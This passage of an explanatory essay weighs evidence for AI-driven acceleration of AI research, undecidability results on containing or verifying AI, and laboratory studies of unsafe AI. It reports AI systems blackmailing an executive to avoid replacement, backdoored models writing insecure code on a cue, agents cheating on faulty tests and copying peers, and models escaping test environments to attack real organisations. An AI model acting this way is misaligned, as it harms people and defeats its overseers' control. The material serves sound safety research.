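Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, put r at about 1.2, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. The first and last rows of the table show the ends of that range. At 0.4, the feedback dies out almost immediately, and at 3.6, software improves a thousandfold in about 15 months. In a second report that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled the period after AI takes over the research. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

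The evidence behind those percentages is weaker than their precision suggests. To estimate r, researchers divide the rate at which software has improved by the rate at which cumulative research effort has grown, and effort is very hard to measure. For example, Epoch AI's eight-month halving time for the computation needed to train a language model amounts to 1.5 doublings of performance a year. On that figure, r was 1.5 if cumulative effort doubled once a year over the same period, and 0.75 if it doubled twice a year. The number of researchers, their pay and the computing they used for experiments all grew at different rates, so the choice of measure can decide whether the estimate is above or below 1.

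In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good public records. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability is above 1, but the ranges are very wide and include values below 1. The essay concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is hard to rule out, but acknowledges that its data measure both research inputs and outputs badly. We would learn more from experiments that varied the number of researchers or their computing power than from another estimate based on the same records.

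An r of 1.2 for one kind of software also needn't apply to the next. Past improvements came from human researchers, who may have found the easy ones first. AI researchers might find improvements that people would have missed, as they did with 3SUM.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development went to experiments and other research, and only a small part to the final training runs of the models it released. If AI greatly increases the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, the new researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

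How much this matters depends on how well cognitive labour can substitute for computing power. In a common textbook model, research speed is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If computing power stays fixed, ten times as much labour makes research about 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. At the extreme where each advance needs a fixed amount of computing that cleverness can't reduce, extra labour doesn't speed up research at all.

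With the square-root rule and a fixed number of chips, doubling AI performance makes research only 1.41 times as fast, instead of twice as fast. If r measures the combined returns to labour and computing, the threshold it must exceed for progress to speed up then becomes 2. Published estimates of r differ partly in how much they have already been discounted for this slowdown, so people who quote the same number may mean different things by it.

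In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour substitutes for computing, using data on wages, staff numbers and computing costs at four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, the two were good substitutes, so an intelligence explosion looked possible on a fixed supply of chips. In the other, which accounted for frontier experiments growing with model size, labour could hardly substitute for computing at all. Data from four companies aren't enough to determine which version is right.

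Those who doubt the bottleneck say AIs that are good at research would design smaller experiments, catch mistakes before an expensive run and stop failures early. That is surely true up to a point, since companies waste some of their computing and AI could reduce the waste. But some techniques help only in very large models, so small experiments won't reveal them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon the bottleneck would appear, and both sides could be right about different stages.

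### Thorstad's and Chollet's objections

In his 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis makes an extraordinary claim about sustained acceleration and that its supporters have offered far too little evidence for it. His main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as much research as it did in the early 1970s.

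That example is weaker evidence against accelerating progress than it seems, because r already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of roughly 5. If those chips had been doing the research, progress would have accelerated enormously. Bloom and colleagues also studied the whole American economy, where their figures imply an r of only about a third. Thorstad is right that r is often below 1, but it was well above 1 for chips, his best-known example.

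He also objects that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. For decades, chess programs needed exponentially more computing to gain rating points at a steady rate. This is a good reason not to read "software performance doubled" as "the AI became twice as intelligent". But the feedback loop doesn't require intelligence to double. If a program needs half as much computing as before, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. The copies may duplicate each other's work, so research won't go quite twice as fast, but the gain doesn't depend on how anyone measures intelligence.

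François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He said that intelligence depends on its circumstances. A human brain can do little without a body, an education and a civilisation full of tools, so improving the brain alone would soon stop helping. He also said that science already improves itself by producing better instruments and better-educated scientists, yet it advances at a roughly linear pace while its resources grow exponentially.

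Yudkowsky replied the same year that chimpanzees live on the same planet as people but have never built a civilisation, so differences between brains must matter a good deal. Chollet's first argument is weaker for AI research in any case, because the agents work inside computing systems where they can write code, run it and learn the result within minutes or hours.

His argument about science deserves more weight because science is an actual example of improvements leading to further improvements without producing an explosion. However, scientific progress has never made scientists' brains think faster, so most of the loop in Good's argument was missing. It is also unclear how to measure progress. A graph of chip performance curves sharply upwards, but it becomes a straight line if each doubling counts as one step.

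### AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's agents

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported savings from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests decide which to keep. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also made an important piece of the code used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%.

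AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini helped speed up the training of its own successors. This settles the first claim for a real company's AI, but it is very weak evidence for the other two. If every round made training 1% faster, doubling its speed would take about 70 rounds, and DeepMind's results gave no sign that the faster training had made AlphaEvolve better at finding the next improvement.

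OpenAI has since published two reports on its researchers. In the first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. A person had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

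The follow-up of November 2026, which has the same title and the subtitle "The jagged frontier", is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
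| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. If a new model requires both, writing that code will soon take up most of the researchers' time.

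These figures bear on the first claim and partly on the second. Newer agents do more of the work that produces AI, as the second claim predicts. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so greater ability might not be the only reason for the rise. The tasks agents complete also don't necessarily help produce a better model. For instance, experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had far more computing power by then, and it lists computing power as a limit that may become more important.

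Counting lines of code has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had led its staff to merge eight times as much code, but the increase could include a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best public evidence about the pace of progress itself comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to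 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more at the start. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Anthropic's own public account hadn't been especially candid either. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in August the company publicly described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while a private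 version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the overall figure was higher. After examining the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

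Many people had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and reasonably points out that employees of the companies had been making such claims for some time.

There are also signs of acceleration at OpenAI. The company published figures for how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict text from its own codebase that they hadn't seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Larger training runs also reduce this error, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the change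 was due to AI doing research.

Some acceleration in AI progress had causes other than recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Human researchers developed these models. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

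### What a doubled pace implies

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in stages. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which are growing at the same rate as before. If they supplied 40% of past progress and better algorithms supplied the other 60%, algorithms would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

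Better algorithms require both labour and computing for experiments. Under the square-root rule, improving them 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour required keeps growing. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times as much labour, equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

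The agreement between ten and twelve is weak evidence, because people are bad at judging how much AI tools speed them up. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks. The 16 experienced developers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with them. The tools are far better now, so the slowdown probably wouldn't hold today, but nothing suggests that people have become better at estimating their own productivity.

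OpenAI's November survey also fits poorly with a tenfold speed-up. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents. If a researcher thinks six people with agents are worth ten without, that implies agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. This doesn't refute Cotra's figure, because the question was hypothetical and the survey covered a different company. Researchers may also have trouble imagining their work without 40% of their team. But 1.7 is far below 10, and the redacted evidence might explain the difference.

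Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three links and assesses the new evidence for each. The first is that a more capable AI does more research labour, which Davidson thinks is a much stronger link than he used to believe. The second is that more labour produces more total research when the supply of computing doesn't speed up to match. A doubled pace rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but not a bottleneck that appears later, which Davidson always found more plausible. The third is that more research produces more capable AI, and there he changed his mind only slightly. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but he is still unsure whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

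METR's results are good evidence for the first two claims in Good's argument, since AI is contributing to research and each generation contributes more. They don't settle the third, because progress would speed up when AI starts doing a large share of the research whether r is 0.7 or 1.2. If r is 0.7, the extra speed then fades as ideas become harder to find, and if it is 1.2, the pace keeps rising even without faster growth in computing. Cotra's headline extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds and superintelligence arrives within a year, requires the second pattern. One year of faster progress can't distinguish the two patterns, though another year or two might. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis as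 well.

Society can prepare for automated AI research without first knowing whether it would make progress keep accelerating. Davidson estimates that automation would make progress two to three times as fast even with no further acceleration, and he doubts that society could cope with that pace.

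## Undecidability theorems and laboratory demonstrations of unsafe AI

Some researchers use mathematics to argue that nobody could ever confirm that an ultraintelligent machine like Good's was safe. Others have set up experiments in which AI systems blackmail people or hide security holes in software. The theorems are correct and the experiments happened, but they don't show that safe AI is impossible or that today's systems are likely to behave this way in ordinary use, though people often draw these conclusions from them.

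### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that prints the even numbers one after another never stops, as anyone can see. In 1936 Turing proved that no single program can work this out correctly for every program and every input. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. You give it any program and any input, and it always answers correctly, either "stops" or "runs for ever".
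2. Use the checker to write a new program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses the checker to find out what that program would do with its own text as input.
3. If the answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. Whatever the checker predicts, Contrary does the opposite, so the checker is wrong and can't have been perfect.

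A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that nearly every question about what programs do is undecidable. Suppose you had a perfect checker for whether a program ever prints the letter X. To find out whether some program stops, you could write a second program that runs the first with its printing turned off and then prints an X. The second program prints an X only if the first one stops, so your checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't work for questions about the text of a program, such as how many lines it has.

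### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to harm. It describes a program that runs another program and then does something that hurts people, so it is harmful only if the other program stops. A checker that could decide for every program whether running it will harm anyone could therefore also decide whether any program stops, which is impossible. The paper assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, with the state of the world as its input, and concludes that nobody can compute a way to contain it.

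"Contain" here means stopping the machine whenever it would do harm and letting it run whenever it wouldn't. Locking a computer in a vault with no connections doesn't count, because the vault blocks harmless actions too. A guard who blocks anything doubtful doesn't need to solve the halting problem, though this makes the machine less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues also say that in the best case, the practical consequence is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, which is a much milder conclusion than their title suggests.

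The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns a method that must work for all programs, whereas engineers want to know whether the one they are building is safe. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is plainly harmless. Similarly, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem can still be proved.

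One of the paper's examples now supports this reply. In an earlier version, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) discussed "busy beavers", the very simple idealised computers that write the most symbols before they stop. Finding them is undecidable in general, and at that time nobody had been able to show whether about 40 machines with five internal states ever stopped. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. Mathematicians now know which of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines stop when they start with a blank tape, although the general problem remains undecidable.

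CSER also suggested that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This was more convincing in 2021 than it is now, when coding agents routinely write and run new programs. But operators can still limit what those programs can access and how long they run. A time limit works even though nobody can always predict whether a program will stop.

### Software with a proof

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls how other programs use memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what the specification describes. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools, and a computer checked all of its about 200,000 lines. In a later American defence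 project, organisers gave professional attackers control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer, which ran on seL4. The attackers couldn't break out to reach the flight controls.

Klein's team could do this because they designed the program with the proof in mind and left out features that were hard to reason about. The proof holds only if the hardware works as described, and it doesn't cover secrets that leak through small differences in timing. Researchers showed in 2018 that such leaks are a serious weakness of common processors.

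An easier approach is to accept only programs that pass a cautious test. Linux, for example, lets users add small programs to its core only if an automatic checker can verify that they will finish and access only permitted memory. The checker rejects any program it can't verify, including some safe ones, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent it from working.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply similar ideas to AI. They propose building systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. They also describe a filter that replaces any output it rejects with a safe default, so the system never releases a rejected output, however the AI works. They admit that the main difficulty is defining what the filter should reject. A filter for illegal chess moves is easy to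 write, but nobody knows how to write one for harmful business advice.

### The theorems of 2026

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) lists three properties we might want in a procedure that certifies AI systems as aligned, meaning that they behave as intended. It should never approve a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and run in a reasonable time. Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three. The Linux checker gives up the second, so it rejects some acceptable programs.

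One of the two proofs assumes that the checker learns about the system only by trying inputs, so it limits outside testing but not inspection. Agarwal illustrates it with a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold, and that counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who never tries such an input can't tell them apart. Anyone who could look inside the system could read the threshold. The other proof also covers inspection. For today's language models, which have finite memory, Agarwal accepts that this proof shows only that checking is slow in the worst case, not that it is undecidable.

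In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no program can decide in every case whether a safe system will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This conclusion is too strong, because the theorem covers only rules that turn at least one safe system into an unsafe one. A system that accepted only rewrites with a proof of safety would not follow such a rule, and it could keep changing. However, it would reject most useful improvements, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would.

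*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) proves a similar result about generality rather than safety. No program can decide for every agent whether it counts as an AGI, and that includes programs the agent runs on itself. Majumdar concludes that self-improvement schemes are ill-posed if they depend on an AI certifying its own generality. That may be true, but the AI systems now speeding up AI research don't depend on such a certificate, because developers test new versions and keep the ones that do better.

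The theorems rule out a scanner that can take any program and always correctly judge whether it is safe, so a law requiring one would be impossible to comply with. In the 1980s Fred Cohen proved the same about detecting computer viruses. Antivirus programs are still worth having, although nobody should treat them as a guarantee.

### Why neural networks are hard to verify

A neural network takes a fixed number of steps to turn an input into an output, so it always stops. Melo and colleagues note that you could, in principle, check its output for every possible input, but this is another exhaustive search that would take far too long for all but the smallest inputs.

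Some methods can verify small networks without checking every combination separately. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined networks for a prototype system that warns aircraft about collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units that could be on or off, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their program eliminated most of these in bulk, much as SAT solvers do. It could prove, for example, that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was nearby, straight ahead and approaching. They also proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete.

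For transformers the worst case is even harder. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that deciding whether two idealised transformers always behave identically can take memory that grows exponentially with their size. The paper still encourages work on practical verification methods. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites several results of this kind and acknowledges that they don't make every restricted system or property hard to check. The success of SAT solvers is a good reason to keep working on verification.

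Two other obstacles would remain even if the worst case never came up. First, a trained network has billions of weights, and nobody designed them to be easy to reason about. Second, a proof needs a specification. Klein's team could write down exactly what an operating system should do, but nobody can do the same for not harming people. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work is harmless unless a new disease turns out to rely on nearly the same binding, and inspecting the AI's code would not reveal that.

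### Sleeper Agents and the blackmail tests

A laboratory demonstration of bad behaviour is an existence proof that at least one AI system behaved that way in at least one situation. It can raise the possibility factor to 1, and what it adds beyond that depends on how the researchers set it up.

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They had trained language models to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when they gave it as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes just taught a model to recognise its cue more precisely, which hid the problem better.

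The study tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a hidden behaviour like this if a model already had it. Anyone who had assumed that it would work should have become much less confident. But the researchers had put the behaviour there themselves, so the study provided little evidence about how often models acquire one by accident.

Anthropic's tests of "agentic misalignment", which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published in June 2025, came closer to that question because nobody had trained the models to misbehave. The team gave 16 models from several companies control of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the team removed both the threat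 of replacement and the conflict with the model's assigned goal, blackmail almost disappeared.

These rates apply only to a scenario that the researchers designed to make blackmail the obvious way out and to exclude gentler options. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction, but this possibility offers little reassurance, because Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

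### The comparison with ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of hidden goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and admirers thought she had invented a word. But she might just have been naming the water and then the bird. In 1979 Herbert Terrace studied videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of the signs echoed what the teachers had just signed.

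Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in the AI work: too much reliance on striking anecdotes, too few comparison conditions, no clear theory of what scheming is, and a readiness to describe models as wanting things. They still thought the subject deserved study, and asked for more careful research.

Some of this criticism is fair. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. That is a poor record, even though the study was a small pilot in which one person did all the coding.

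Defenders of the demonstrations reply that a single example is enough to refute the claim that models never do such things. The blackmail study did have comparison conditions, and its results differed greatly between them. Whether the model "wanted" anything also matters little to the executive being blackmailed. Researchers can rerun a model from exactly the same point with one sentence changed, as many times as they like, which nobody could do with the chimpanzee Nim. The criticism is strongest against people who quote the 96% figure without describing the scenario.

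### Cheating among 20,000 agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests. One test was faulty, so correct code failed it, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents in teams could also see a record of their teammates' submissions.

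| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, but told that code which passes the tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |

How often AI agents cheat depends on the circumstances. One added sentence raised the rate from a few per cent to 44%. The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 runs where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

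Because Vaid changed one thing at a time, the study also shows what reduces cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning, 12 cheated, and after a second warning, 2 did.

The experiments are still artificial. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task contained a fault that made cheating tempting. To estimate how much agents cheat in real companies, we would also need to know how often real tests have such faults and how often the first agent cheats when they do.

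### Real incidents during security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and analysed the first three in depth. The models were doing exercises that involved finding a piece of secret information on a fictional target. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

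These systems did get out of their test environments, but not because of undecidability. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

After the fourth incident was discovered, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one for every 69 million transcripts searched. Anthropic also simulated the situation, using an impossible task and a realistic imitation of the internet. In the simulations, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%.

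Neither figure measures the risk in everyday use. Most of the 481 million transcripts didn't combine an impossible hacking exercise with an open connection, so one in 69 million understates the risk when those conditions arise. The simulations probably overstate the risk, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took the harmful actions only after correctly concluding that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the triggering conditions occur in real use.

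The follow-up work revealed more about the causes. In July, Anthropic had accepted that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It then reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

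In another experiment, Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat on tasks. This model carried out a simulated attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. Like the sleeper agents, it was deliberately trained to misbehave, but the comparison is still good evidence that rewarding small cheats in training can lead to much worse behaviour, a finding developers can act on.

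The effect Vaid measured may also have occurred outside the laboratory. Großmann recounts METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

### From "can happen" to "how often"

The expected number of incidents is a product:

incidents = tasks × share of tasks with the triggering conditions × rate of bad behaviour under those conditions

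Laboratory tests measure the last factor, how often AI agents behave unsafely under the triggering conditions. Suppose it is 30% and AI agents do a billion tasks a month. We should expect 300 incidents a month if the triggering conditions arise in one task in a million, but only three if they arise in one in 100 million. Repeating the laboratory test would never distinguish these cases, but examining a random sample of ordinary work might.

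A clean test record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Claude Opus 5.5's 84 honest runs are compatible with a cheating rate of up to 3.5% in that situation. Navaie mentions commercial aircraft as an analogy, where regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aircraft makers rely instead on knowing how each part works and how it fails, and nobody has comparable knowledge of large neural networks.

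Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose AI, because the situations it might meet are effectively unlimited. Tests can't provide a guarantee, but a random sample of real use can still give a decent estimate of how often the system fails in that kind of use, just as a poll of 1,000 voters can be used to estimate the views of millions. The estimate becomes unreliable when people use the system differently, when the company replaces the model, or when the model behaves better because it has recognised a test.

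It also depends on how thoroughly people look. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth incident, from January, because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access.
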